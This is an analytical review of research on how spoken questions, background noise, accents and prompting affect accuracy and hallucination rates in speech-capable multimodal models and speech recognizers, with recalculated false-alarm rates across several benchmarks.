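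Raising the output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens with the ordinary prompt changed spoken accuracy by at most 0.2 points overall. A general instruction to think step by step added 2.4 points to Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the spoken puzzles. In a separate run, the full prompt added 17.6 points. An instruction to list the people and use the required answer format added 10.4 points in that run, and the format alone accounted for 4.0 of them.

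Part of the loss may come from a change in how the models answer. Phi-4-Multimodal wrote out its reasoning for typed puzzles, but 97% of its replies to spoken ones were shorter than 30 characters. A model that answers "No" without working through the steps will do badly even if it recovered every word and has no false expectations about the world.

To test whether misheard names could explain the gap, Hsu, Tian and colleagues replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 86.0%, which shows that strange names do little harm. But each person must have kept largely the same string throughout a puzzle, or the puzzle would have been unsolvable. In speech, a model might hear "Ka" in one sentence and "Kai" in the next, which would break the chain of reasoning. The test doesn't measure how much harm this inconsistency causes.

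The other three task types showed small gaps between typed and spoken accuracy with the ordinary prompt. In these tasks, the models had to judge which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the right order, whether a set of directions leads back to the start, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Hsu, Tian and colleagues argue that such questions depend on overall meaning, which survives compression. The typed scores suggest instead that the models had little accuracy to lose. Both were close to the 50% chance level on several of these tasks even in text. Qwen2.5-Omni, for instance, scored 52.8% on typed directions.

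Prompts that guided the models through each task raised most of the typed scores, and several new gaps appeared between typed and spoken scores. The table gives the typed score minus the spoken score in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better with speech.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, ordinary prompt | Qwen2.5-Omni, step-by-step prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, ordinary prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, step-by-step prompt |
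|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | −1.2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| Directions | −5.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 15.6 |
| Sports | 0.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Web of lies | 34.0 | 26.4 | 40.8 | 12.0 |

Across all four tasks, the gap grew from 7.1 to 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 13.1 to 14.9 for Phi-4-Multimodal. These models clearly struggle to keep track of people in speech, but their performance also suffers in other ways.

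### Comparisons that change more than the question

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Its test, VERA, has 2,931 questions on competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and general facts. GPT-5, answering in text, solved 74.8% of the mathematics problems, while GPT-realtime, an OpenAI voice model of the time, solved 6.1%. Across the five subjects, GPT-5 averaged 51.7% and GPT-realtime averaged 11.3%.

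GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, so most of that difference may have nothing to do with speech. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, scored 10.4% on the mathematics and 16.5% overall in text. GPT-realtime trails GPT-4o by about 5 points and GPT-5 by about 40. The text models could also search the web, but GPT-realtime could not.

Lin and colleagues deliberately chose accuracy-oriented text models. They argue that a voice model given typed input is still built for speed, so using one as the baseline would understate what a person gives up by talking instead of typing. This is a sensible way to compare products, but it cannot isolate the effect of speaking the question. They describe the study as a diagnosis of existing systems, not a causal experiment.

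Lin and colleagues also built a transcribe-then-answer system around GPT-5, so that the spoken and text systems had the same reasoning ability. It solved 59.1% of the mathematics problems, 15.7 percentage points fewer than GPT-5 did in text. They attribute most of this loss to the last stage, where a smaller model turned GPT-5's reasoning into a spoken explanation and sometimes introduced contradictions. On the long-document questions, which required an exact quotation, the system scored 0.2%, against 80.8% for GPT-5 in text. The system also had to speak its answers, so these gaps are a poor measure of how well it understood the questions.

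The comparison is closer in *CCFQA*, by Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), a set of 1,800 factual questions in each of eight languages. Native speakers read the questions aloud, clearly and in a neutral tone. A speech recognizer then transcribed the recordings, and the speakers redid any that it got badly wrong. This makes the audio unusually clean and also filters out pronunciations that are hard for machines to recognize.

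Four open models answered both the typed and the spoken versions. In English, Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 54.4% typed to 31.3% spoken, while the larger Qwen2.5-Omni barely changed, from 60.3% to 58.5%. The other two did better in speech, with Phi-4-Multimodal rising from 28.7% to 56.5% and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni from 26.7% to 41.4%. A clean recording contains no more facts than the text, so these two models' lower typed scores probably reflect trouble with the typed prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. Du and colleagues note that some models knew the facts but did not follow the instruction to answer without an explanation.

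GPT-4o-mini, the commercial model, answered the typed questions, and its audio version answered the spoken ones. The audio version did worse by 7 points in English, 27 in Mandarin and 41 in Cantonese. Neither the recordings nor the languages alone can explain these losses, because the larger Qwen2.5-Omni lost nothing on the same Mandarin questions and less than 2 points on the Cantonese ones. The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on which languages a model's speech training covered.

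### Lost right answers and unsupported ones

None of the scores so far separates invented answers from incomplete ones. VERA comes closer, because Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 label each wrong answer with one or more of 16 error types. An "unsupported fact" is a statement that is false or contradicts the question, and "fabricated context" is a reference to something that does not exist, such as an earlier conversation. Other labels cover answers to a different question, misinterpretations, refusals and replies that never reach a conclusion.

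They report how far each system's rate for a label was above or below the overall rate. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of unsupported facts was 47 percentage points below the overall rate. Since no rate can be negative, the overall rate must be at least 47%, so unsupported facts were very common among the failures. Qwen2.5-Omni more often failed to reach any conclusion. The system built around GPT-5 was 27 points above the overall rate for unsupported facts, although it was the most accurate of the voice systems. These rates cover only wrong answers, so a system can have a high rate and still state fewer unsupported facts in total.

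The label "unsupported fact" is also too broad to identify a cause, because it covers a wrong date whether the model misrecognized the question, had not learned the date, or garbled it in speech. GPT-realtime and Google's voice model produced fewer unfinished and off-target answers than the others. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a model that streams speech cannot retract what it has already output, so it continues fluently from a bad start.

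Du and colleagues graded each answer as right or wrong and also measured how many words it shares with the reference answer. They treat high overlap with low accuracy as an indirect sign of hallucination, because such answers are fluent and on topic but false. The overlap score is also called F1, but it is different from the F1 for yes/no questions. If the reference is "Wrangell–St. Elias National Park" and the model answers "Death Valley National Park", two of the four words match (counting "Wrangell–St." as one), so the overlap is 50% even though the answer is wrong.

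Qwen2-Audio's accuracy over the eight languages fell from 30.6% to 17.0% when the questions were spoken instead of typed, but its average overlap with the correct answers barely changed, from 27.9% to 27.7%. If the model had begun to refuse or ask for repetition, the overlap should have fallen too, because such replies share few words with the correct answers. It probably gave plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4o-mini's overlap did drop, from 63.9% to 47.7%, so its losses could include more refusals or more answers unrelated to the question.

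Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Du and colleagues measure consistency between text and speech by dividing the lower of a model's two average accuracies by the higher. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-Multimodal both score 62.7%, although GPT-4o-mini did worse in speech than in text and Phi-4-Multimodal did better. A model that answered only half the questions correctly in text and only the other half in speech would score 100%.

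A stricter test compares the two answers to each question. If b questions out of N are right only when typed and c are right only when spoken, then

accuracy gap = (b − c) / N

share of questions that change between right and wrong = (b + c) / N

The share of items that change between right and wrong can be large even when the accuracy gap is close to zero. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, compare two written languages. Of 1,000 items, their system got 52 right only in English and 7 right only in Arabic, so the accuracy gap is 4.5 points, but 5.9% of the items changed between right and wrong.

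ImageEval 2026 is a competition on images from 18 Arab countries. Its spoken part builds on *Said Aloud, Read Different* (2026) by Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, which examines whether multimodal models give stable answers across speech and text. Competitors receive a photograph, a spoken question and three spoken options. Examples in *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks* (2026) include what a teapot is most likely made of, and whether umbrellas in a market give shade, mark the edge of a stall or are decoration. A wrong choice is a false statement about the picture, but because the model has to choose an option, the test cannot show whether it would have said the same thing unprompted.

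A separate part of the competition tests hallucination with three written statements about each photograph. One is true, and the other two fit the culture but not the picture. For example, people might expect guests at a gathering to sit on the patterned rugs, but the photograph supports only a decorative use. The counterfactual hallucination rate is the share of items with the true statement accepted in which the model also accepts a false one. The organizers' English baseline, a small model, recognized the true statement in 94.0% of items but labeled all three correctly in only 68.4%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 27%, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed these errors.

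The competing systems all scored zero on that measure because they used the rule that exactly one statement is true, so they could not accept two. They still picked false statements. The system by Pasa and colleagues did so in 5.1% of English items and 9.6% of Arabic ones.

These statements are written, so the competition doesn't measure whether a model is more likely to accept a false statement when it is spoken. Park and colleagues made that comparison by recording yes/no questions about objects, and found more errors with clean speech than with text.

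## Adding noise to spoken questions

Park and colleagues built their test, RePOPE-Spk, from all 8,185 questions in RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein's corrected version of POPE. They tested two Google models, the commercial Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open Gemma-3n, on these questions about photographs. The models received the questions as text, as clean synthesized speech, and as the same speech mixed with one of five kinds of noise at 5 or 0 dB. Google has since released newer versions of both models, so the results are a better guide to how noise causes errors than to how often current assistants make them.

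Averaged over the three versions of the test, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 94.6% of the typed questions correctly, 91.7% of the clean spoken ones, 82.3% with noise at 5 dB and 74.4% at 0 dB. Gemma-3n scored 90.2%, 83.3%, 67.0% and 60.5% under the same conditions. Park and colleagues report in their abstract that errors increase by 3% with clean speech and by up to 20% with noise. Those figures match Gemini's results, but Gemma's accuracy fell by about 7 points with clean speech and 30 with noise at 0 dB. Each version has about 2,700 questions, so sampling error accounts for only a point or two.

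The kind of noise mattered less than its level. On the random version at 0 dB, Gemini scored 69.6% with natural sounds such as rain and wind, and 77.7% with indoor sounds such as mouse clicks and knocks on a door. One likely reason is that clicks leave gaps in which the question can be heard, while rain covers all of it.

### How often the models reported absent objects

Park and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate. Calculating it with the formula given earlier requires the ratio of "yes" to "no" questions in each version, which can be worked out from accuracy, precision and recall.

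Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and π for the share of questions about objects that are present. As shares of all questions, the false alarms are then πR/P − πR and the missed objects are π(1 − R). Together these are all the errors:

1 − A = π(1 − R) + π(R/P − R) = π(1 + R/P − 2R)

Solving for π, and then dividing the false alarms by the share of questions about absent objects, gives

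π = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

false-alarm rate = π(R/P − R) / (1 − π)

For Gemma on the random version at 0 dB, accuracy (A) is 58.6%, precision (P) is 50.3% and recall (R) is 95.8%. These figures give an R/P of 1.905, so the share of positive questions (π) is 0.414/0.989 = 0.419. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.396/0.581, or 68%.

The table gives the results for the random version. The false-alarm rates are derived rather than published, and the noise rows use scores averaged over the five kinds of noise.

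| Question | Gemini 1.5 Flash: accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate (derived) | Gemma-3n: accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 96.8% | 96.2% | 3% | 91.6% | 95.6% | 11% |
| Clean speech | 92.5% | 89.1% | 5% | 82.0% | 92.9% | 26% |
| 5 dB | 82.0% | 94.7% | 27% | 65.1% | 94.9% | 56% |
| 0 dB | 73.8% | 95.0% | 41% | 58.6% | 95.8% | 68% |

The random version has about 1,600 questions about absent objects. Gemma wrongly answered "yes" to roughly 180 of them when they were given as text and 1,100 when they were given as speech at 0 dB. Its accuracy at 0 dB was 58.6%, about what a model would get by always answering "no".

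Both models missed more of the objects in the photographs when the questions were spoken without noise than when they were typed. Adding noise brought recall back up to about 95%, presumably because the models said "yes" more often and not because they recognized objects better. Gemini said "yes" to 42% of the typed questions and 64% of the spoken questions at 0 dB, and Gemma to 46% and 80%.

The algebra also lets us check the published scores. The questions are the same in every condition, so π should be too, and on the random version it is always between 42% and 44%. On the adversarial version, Gemini's typed scores imply 48% and its scores at 0 dB imply 44%. Its typed recall is also 88.4% on the adversarial version but 96.2% on the random one, although the versions are supposed to differ only in their absent objects. Gemini's typed scores are therefore slightly inconsistent, perhaps because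 some answers were neither "yes" nor "no", and the random version is safer to use.

### Whether noise exposes a default answer

A model that can't make out a spoken question may default to "yes". It may also mistake the object's name for that of something visible in the photograph. If the sound of heavy rain makes it mistake "toaster" for "skier", it may answer "yes" because the photograph shows a skier, even though there is no toaster. Either behavior would produce high recall and many false alarms.

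Associations between objects explain the extra errors less well, because they should cause more false alarms on the adversarial version, where the absent objects suit the scene. Gemma showed this pattern with typed questions, with derived false-alarm rates of 16% on the adversarial version and 11% on the random one. At 0 dB the rates were 65% and 68%, so the additional "yes" answers had little to do with whether the object suited the scene.

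Defaulting to "yes" when a question is unintelligible could account for most of the change. Suppose noise makes a share q of the questions unintelligible, and the model says "yes" to all of these but treats the rest like clean speech. Gemma's false-alarm rate of 68% then implies that q is 57%, because 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.26 is about 0.68, where 0.26 is its false-alarm rate on clean speech. The same q predicts a recall of 97%, close to the measured 95.8%. For Gemini, q is 38% and the predicted recall is 93%, compared with a measured 95.0%. However, mishearing the object's name as that of a visible object would produce the same numbers.

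Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Park and colleagues tested only on the adversarial version, showed the opposite pattern. With natural sounds at 0 dB, its recall fell from 94.7% to 49.6%, so it denied or failed to confirm about half of the objects present. Its derived false-alarm rate rose only from 5% to 8%. In the same noise, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a recall of 94.9% and a derived false-alarm rate of 47%.

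In noise, the newer model was more accurate than the older one (73.4% against 71.2%) but had a lower F1 score (62.2% against 74.3%). Park and colleagues conclude that the newer model did worse, but F1 favors models that answer "yes" more often.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall gives a fairer comparison, because the difference is zero for any model that ignores the question, whether it always says "yes", always says "no" or guesses. In this condition the difference is 48 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 89 on typed questions. The two models kept a similar amount of the information they needed, and differed mainly in how they answered when they lacked it.

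Other evidence also suggests that the default depends on the model. *HalluAudio* (2026), which tests models for hallucinations about the contents of recordings, finds that Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio answer "yes" too often for both speech and other sounds. Phi-4-Multimodal is more balanced and somewhat conservative. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the highest rates of refusing questions it could have answered.

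That last finding suggests another explanation for the low recall. If Gemini 2.5 Flash often replied that it could not make out the question, and the scoring treated this as "no", recall would fall sharply while false alarms stayed rare. Such replies would not be hallucinations. Mishearing could also shift answers toward "no" if the misheard word usually named something not in the photograph.

Park and colleagues report neither abstentions nor what the models heard, so their scores can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right. The most useful addition would be a transcript of each noisy question, or the model's answer when asked which object the question was about. A second control would be to replace the object's name with noise. A model that still answers "yes" to "Is there a … in the picture?" is defaulting to "yes", because there is no name to mishear.

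### Image order, examples and reasoning prompts

Changing the order of the inputs could cause large losses in accuracy even with clean speech. Park and colleagues normally gave the photograph first and the question second. When they reversed the order on the adversarial version, Gemini's accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.9% to 90.1%, but Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 69.0%, about what it scored at 5 dB with the usual order (68.7%).

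The recording was identical in both orders, so Gemma's extra errors did not come from worse audio. They also differed from the errors in noise. Recall dropped from 92.9% to 82.0% while the derived false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 41%, so Gemma both missed and invented more objects. Park and colleagues suspect that Gemma's training included few inputs in this order. They did not test typed questions with the photograph second, a comparison that would show whether the problem is specific to speech.

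They also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash worked examples before the question. The table shows its accuracy on the adversarial version, with natural sounds as the noise.

| Examples | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 79.6% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.1% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 84.7% | 78.1% |

With clean speech, giving the model one example raised the false-alarm rate to about 45%, as high as loud noise did without any examples. The model may have copied the example's answer or mixed up the two photographs. Since this happened with clear speech, a high rate of false "yes" answers is not in itself evidence that the model misheard the question.

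Giving Gemini five examples helped in noise but made almost no difference in clean speech. At 0 dB, the examples cut the derived false-alarm rate from 47% to 31%, while recall fell only from 94.9% to 91.0%. Examples cannot restore sound that the noise has covered, so some of the original false alarms must have come from questions that Gemini could have answered correctly with the information it had. Ten examples were slightly worse than five.

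Park and colleagues tested reasoning prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with the adversarial version and natural sounds. F1 and accuracy diverged most clearly with these prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate (derived) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, ordinary prompt | 94.6% | 94.7% | 5% | 94.0% |
| 0 dB, ordinary prompt | 73.4% | 49.6% | 8% | 62.2% |
| 0 dB, think step by step | 70.6% | 95.1% | 48% | 73.5% |
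| 0 dB, describe the image first | 77.6% | 83.0% | 27% | 76.6% |
| 0 dB, transcribe the question first | 79.1% | 83.7% | 24% | 77.8% |
| 0 dB, describe and transcribe | 79.7% | 81.1% | 21% | 77.9% |

Telling the model to think step by step raised F1 by 11 points and lowered accuracy by almost 3. The model missed 5 of every 100 present objects instead of 50, but it invented 48 of every 100 absent ones instead of 8. Park and colleagues count this as improved robustness, but someone who wants to avoid hallucinations would prefer the ordinary prompt.

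The same model, given the same recordings, leaned toward "no" or "yes" depending on a short written instruction, so the noise itself only weakly determines the direction of the errors.

Asking for a transcript first raised accuracy by 5.7 points over the ordinary prompt and widened the difference between recall and false-alarm rate from 42 to 59 points. The model could evidently recover more of the question than it used when it answered at once. Park and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to prompts that direct attention to the audio, but asking for a description of the image helped nearly as much. The two prompts differed in accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 40 of 2,684 questions. The results support the more modest conclusion that almost any relevant intermediate step helps. Even with both steps, accuracy was 15 points lower than with typed questions.

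### Why padding the question seemed to help

Gemini and Gemma both improved when Park and colleagues padded the noisy questions to 5 or 10 seconds. With natural sounds at a stated 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy on the adversarial version rose from 71.2% without padding to 79.7% at 5 seconds and 82.9% at 10. Gemma's rose from 60.4% to 71.1% and 74.7%. The researchers suggest that a longer input may help a model understand the acoustic context.

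There is a duller possibility, which depends on how they calculated the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a question lasts 2 seconds and silence fills the clip to 10. The average power of the speech over the whole clip is then only a fifth of its power while the person is talking. If the researchers matched the noise to that lower average, they added noise with a fifth of the power. During the 2 seconds that matter, the speech would be five times as strong as the noise:

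10 log₁₀(10/2) ≈ 7 dB

The label would still read 0 dB. At 5 seconds the hidden advantage would be 10 log₁₀(5/2), or about 4 dB.

Gemini's scores fit this well. With questions padded to 5 seconds at a stated 0 dB, it scored 79.7%, almost the same as without padding at 5 dB (79.6%). With padding to 10 seconds, it scored between 79.7% and its score on clean speech, as expected if the true level was 7 dB. Gemma's scores fit less well. With padding to 5 seconds, it scored 71.1%, well above its 66.6% without padding at 5 dB, so a 4 dB advantage would not be enough to explain the score. The questions may have been shorter than 2 seconds, which would make the advantage larger, or Gemma may handle longer clips better for some other reason.

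The paper does not state whether the padding was silence or noise, whether it was added before or after the mixing, or which part of the audio the researchers used to measure the power. If they mixed speech and noise at a true 0 dB and added silence afterwards, the improvement would be real and interesting. Repeating the test with the power measured only while the speaker is talking would show whether it is real. Padding the clean questions as well would show whether length matters without noise.

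### Conversation in noise

In most other tests of noise, models hold a conversation or follow an instruction. This is closer to how people use a voice assistant, but the scores make it harder to tell what went wrong.

In *VoiceBench*, Chen and colleagues found that the open speech-input models with OpenAI's Whisper as their encoder were about equally robust to noise, echo and damaged signals. VITA did much worse, and a system that transcribes the question before answering it still outperformed them all. The scores measure answer quality, so they don't show how often the models hallucinated.

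Results for accents were similar. The systems did about equally well with Australian, British and American speakers, but worse with Indian and Philippine ones. VITA, which has a newly built speech encoder, varied most across accents. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system's robustness depends largely on its encoder, which would mean that much of the damage comes from mishearing the question. Mini-Omni complicates this argument because it did worst with accents despite having a Whisper encoder. However, it uses a small version of Whisper, and its backbone has only half a billion parameters.

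Speaking rate mattered more than pitch or volume. The speech-input models got worse when speech was slower than half or faster than one and a half times normal speed. The transcribe-then-answer system handled speeds from a quarter of normal to double.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of speakers' mistakes. Grammatical mistakes lowered the average score by less than 3%, from 3.74 to 3.64. Mispronunciations, such as "phenomemon" for "phenomenon", lowered it by 20%, to 2.98. Even the transcribe-then-answer system fell from 4.68 to 4.00. Mispronouncing one important word can apparently lower the score as much as a general loss of sound quality, even without noise.

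According to *WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the public VoiceBench recordings are all clean, so users of the data cannot repeat the noise tests. *WildSpeech-Bench* has 1,100 requests, most of which come from real conversations with ChatGPT and were synthesized in the voices of children, teenagers, adults and elderly people. Two speakers recorded the last 100, which depend on stress, pauses or similar-sounding words. The noisy versions add either three other people talking at once or sounds from ESC-50, the collection that Park and colleagues used.

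The models replied aloud. Whisper transcribed each reply three times, and GPT-4o mini scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. With clean audio, GPT-4o's audio version averaged 6.29 and Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 6.01. Both kinds of noise clearly lowered the quality of the answers, and other people's voices lowered it more.

These scores do not isolate hallucination either. An answer gets 1 or 2 points if it contains many factual errors, is irrelevant, or has another serious flaw. An error in transcribing the model's spoken reply can also lower the score.

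One example in *WildSpeech-Bench* makes mishearing and hallucination even harder to tell apart. A request mentioned the album *My Arms, Your Hearse*, and the model replied about *My Arms Are Your Grave*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this a hallucination. "Grave" is close to "hearse" in meaning but sounds nothing like it, so rather than simply mishearing the title, the model may well have picked up the right word, or at least the right idea, and then produced a more likely phrase.

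### Several noises at once

*RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops. It tested 11 models on six tasks, with one to four noises playing over the speech to represent a pasture, a storm, a classroom or an outdoor place. The table gives the accuracy of two models on spoken mathematics problems in the outdoor scene, where children play, birds chirp, a stream runs and somebody walks on grass.

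| Noises | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-mini audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 93% |
| 1 | 63% | 49% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% |
| 4 | 5% | 3% |

It is unclear how loud the noise was. One step in the method scales each noise to the same average power as the speech. Two unrelated noises together would then have twice the power of the speech, and four would have four times its power, an SNR of about −6 dB. The easiest noisy condition would be as severe as the hardest one in RePOPE-Spk. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues also state that they fixed the scaling factor at 1, which would leave every noise at its original level.

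One study found that noise reduced accuracy in mathematics far more than in identifying a speaker's gender. With four outdoor noises, Qwen3-Omni identified the gender correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 95.9% in clean audio. The study describes this as a gap between perception and cognition, in which noise disrupts reasoning especially badly.

Mishearing alone could produce much of that gap. A voice reveals the speaker's gender throughout a recording, but a mathematics problem is lost if one number is wrong. Suppose a problem contains seven words that the model must get right, and that each goes wrong as often as a word does in the transcription task. In the pasture scene, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate was 5.1% with two noises, 10.6% with three and 22.0% with four. Starting from 91%, its expected accuracy would be

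91% × (1 − word error rate)⁷

or 63%, 42% and 16%. The measured figures were 64%, 44% and 25%. The number seven is a guess chosen to fit, and the two tasks use different recordings, so this is only a rough argument. Still, it does without any separate damage to reasoning.

The transcripts offer more direct evidence of invention. In the outdoor scene, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate rose from 1.7% without noise to 260% with three noises and 557% with four. Wrong and missing words together cannot exceed the number of words spoken, so a rate above 100% means the model added words. At 557%, it added at least 4.5 words for each word spoken. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe models that ignored the instruction to transcribe and produced conversation or gibberish.

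A model can add words to a transcript even when it has recognized the speech correctly. One recording contained the line "why fades the lotus of the water". Instead of transcribing the line, a model answered it, explaining that the lotus fades as a metaphor for how fleeting life can be. The reply has an error rate of 229% when measured against the seven spoken words.

GPT-4o-mini's audio version had a word error rate of 50% on clean audiobook recordings, but it solved 93% of the clean mathematics problems, which it could not have done if it had misheard half of all words. So for a general-purpose model, word error rate in *RSA-Bench* partly measures whether the model followed the instruction to transcribe.

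On the other tasks, the scoring makes hallucination hard to see. A grading model gives each answer from 0 to 5 points, and both refusals and completely wrong answers get 0. In one case, the tested model was asked how long Martin Luther's Theses took to spread through Germany, and the answer in the recorded passage was two weeks. The model wrote a short history of the Reformation that never mentioned two weeks and received 1 point, whereas saying that it could not tell would have received 0. This scoring slightly favors a model that fills gaps from its general knowledge.

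Some scores are hard to believe. SALMONN, an open model, scored 54.6% for following spoken instructions with four outdoor noises, close to its 58.4% in clean audio, while its word error rate passed 500%. A model with so many word errors is unlikely to have followed the instructions, so the score probably reflects something else.

The classroom scene did the least harm. Qwen3-Omni solved 72% of the mathematics problems with three classroom noises added, against 18% with three outdoor noises. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the pauses between keystrokes, coughs and clock ticks in the classroom, and to outdoor sounds that resemble voices. Park and colleagues' results support the explanation about pauses but give less support to the one about voices, since coughs, laughter and other human sounds did less damage in their tests than natural sounds. Real background speech,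 as in *WildSpeech-Bench*, may have a different effect because it contains words the model can pick up.

Removing the noise first usually made results worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran four noise-reduction programs on recordings from the classroom and pasture scenes. With one classroom noise, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate was 4.2% with the noise left in and between 5.6% and 12.9% after cleaning. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to between 29% and 55%. Questions about spoken passages were a partial exception, as the best program raised scores by almost 3 points. The programs remove some of the speech along with the noise, and losing that detail seems to hurt the models' performance more than the noise does.

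Counts of fabricated content are available for transcription but not for answers to questions. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) labels an output as a hallucination if it is fluent but has no basis in the audio. For Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, the hallucination rate was low on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, but reached 20% on CALLHOME, a noisier collection of telephone calls. Noise is probably only part of the reason, because friends and relatives on the telephone also speak less carefully than politicians giving speeches.

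## Accents and speaker differences

Transcripts give the clearest evidence on accents, because researchers can compare them with what each person said. Ginjala and colleagues ran nine speech recognizers on about 43,000 English recordings under 12 conditions, which included the unaltered audio and versions with noise, echo, silence or deletions.

The recognizers differ in the strength of their language-model priors, which are their expectations about which words tend to follow which. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and maps sound directly to letters. Three versions of Whisper learned these expectations from the transcripts in their training data. The other five recognizers pass the sound to a pretrained text model, as a speech-input model does, so their priors are probably the strongest.

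### Words that nobody said

Added words are the best sign of hallucination among the errors that make up the word error rate, because they match nothing in the speech. The added-word rate is the number of added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table gives this rate for three of the accent groups in the crowd-sourced Common Voice collection.

| Recognizer | Language model | US | Indian | African |
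|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 1.88% | 1.79% | 1.53% |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 1.93% | 3.22% | 4.59% |
| Whisper-medium | Learned from transcripts | 1.30% | 1.53% | 1.15% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 0.96% | 9.62% | 3.63% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Pretrained | 0.89% | 1.05% | 1.15% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained | 0.57% | 0.68% | 0.96% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.77% |
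| Granite-Speech-2B | Pretrained | 0.73% | 0.82% | 0.78% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Pretrained | 1.74% | 3.07% | 1.53% |

Whisper-large-v3 added ten times as many words for Indian accents as for US ones. Of its 495 added words, 43% were repetitions, 48% were function words such as "the", and 9% were new content. It transcribed one speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". "Grow sea" sounds like "go and see", so Whisper seems to have misrecognized a few sounds and then finished the sentence in a more common way. Only two words in the new sentence count as added. The other errors count as wrong words, so the added-word rate misses part of this invention.

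The 9.62% figure probably doesn't describe a typical Indian speaker's experience. The 511 Indian-accented recordings contain only 5,154 words, and Ginjala and colleagues let Whisper write up to 440 tokens for each recording, so a single recording that makes Whisper loop ("the 1st day of the 1st day of…") could add several hundred words. When they resampled the recordings at random, the 95% interval for the word error rate ran from 9.5% to 43.5%. An interval that wide suggests that one or two recordings contain most of the added words.

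Whisper-large-v3 also added no more new content words (46) than the smaller models Whisper-medium (49) and Whisper-small (101). It added more words overall than Whisper-medium only because it added more repetitions and function words, some of which may belong to the same loops.

All five recognizers with a pretrained language model stayed below 3.1% on Indian accents. This suggests that a stronger prior doesn't necessarily override unfamiliar pronunciations, since these systems would then have done worst. Overall word error rates support the same conclusion. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, had a rate of 25.2% for Indian accents and 16.4% for US ones, so an accent gap can arise without a language-model prior. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has a strong prior, at 7.8% and 5.8%.

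A strong language model can still replace an unfamiliar word with a fluent wrong one, which raises the number of wrong words but not the rate of added words. Because the recognizers were trained on different recordings, Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the language model from that of the training data. They suspect that heavy audio compression hurts accented speakers most. Among three recognizers of similar size, the accent gap grew with the amount of compression, but this is weak evidence because there were only three systems and their training differed.

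*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 100 African accents of English. Recognizers built on multimodal language models handled accents better than other open systems but did poorly on specialist names. Most of the leading systems still hallucinated text.

Error rates also differ between speakers in ways that the usual accent labels don't capture. In Fair-Speech, where everyone reads from the same prompts, all nine recognizers had their highest error rates for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Added words account for only 0.4 of those 5.7 percentage points, so the gap comes almost entirely from wrong and missing words, with little sign of invention. The same recognizer's error rate was also about twice as high for men (6.8%) as for women (3.1%), although it did equally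 well for both groups in Common Voice.

### How noise and silence change the gap

Noise can widen a gap in error rates between accents that was small in clean audio. At 10 dB, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents, so the gap roughly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

Ginjala and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the highest group error rate by the lowest. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, this ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.0 with noise added at 10 dB. Part of the rise comes from the 99 Canadian recordings, where the error rate fell from 4.6% to 3.9%. Noise is unlikely to reduce errors, so that part of the rise is probably due to chance.

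Deleting 30% of the audio had the opposite effect and lowered the ratio for every recognizer. This is largely arithmetic. If two groups have error rates of 5% and 10%, and deletion adds 40 points to both, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1, but the second group's error rate is still 5 points higher, so the lower ratio doesn't benefit accented speakers.

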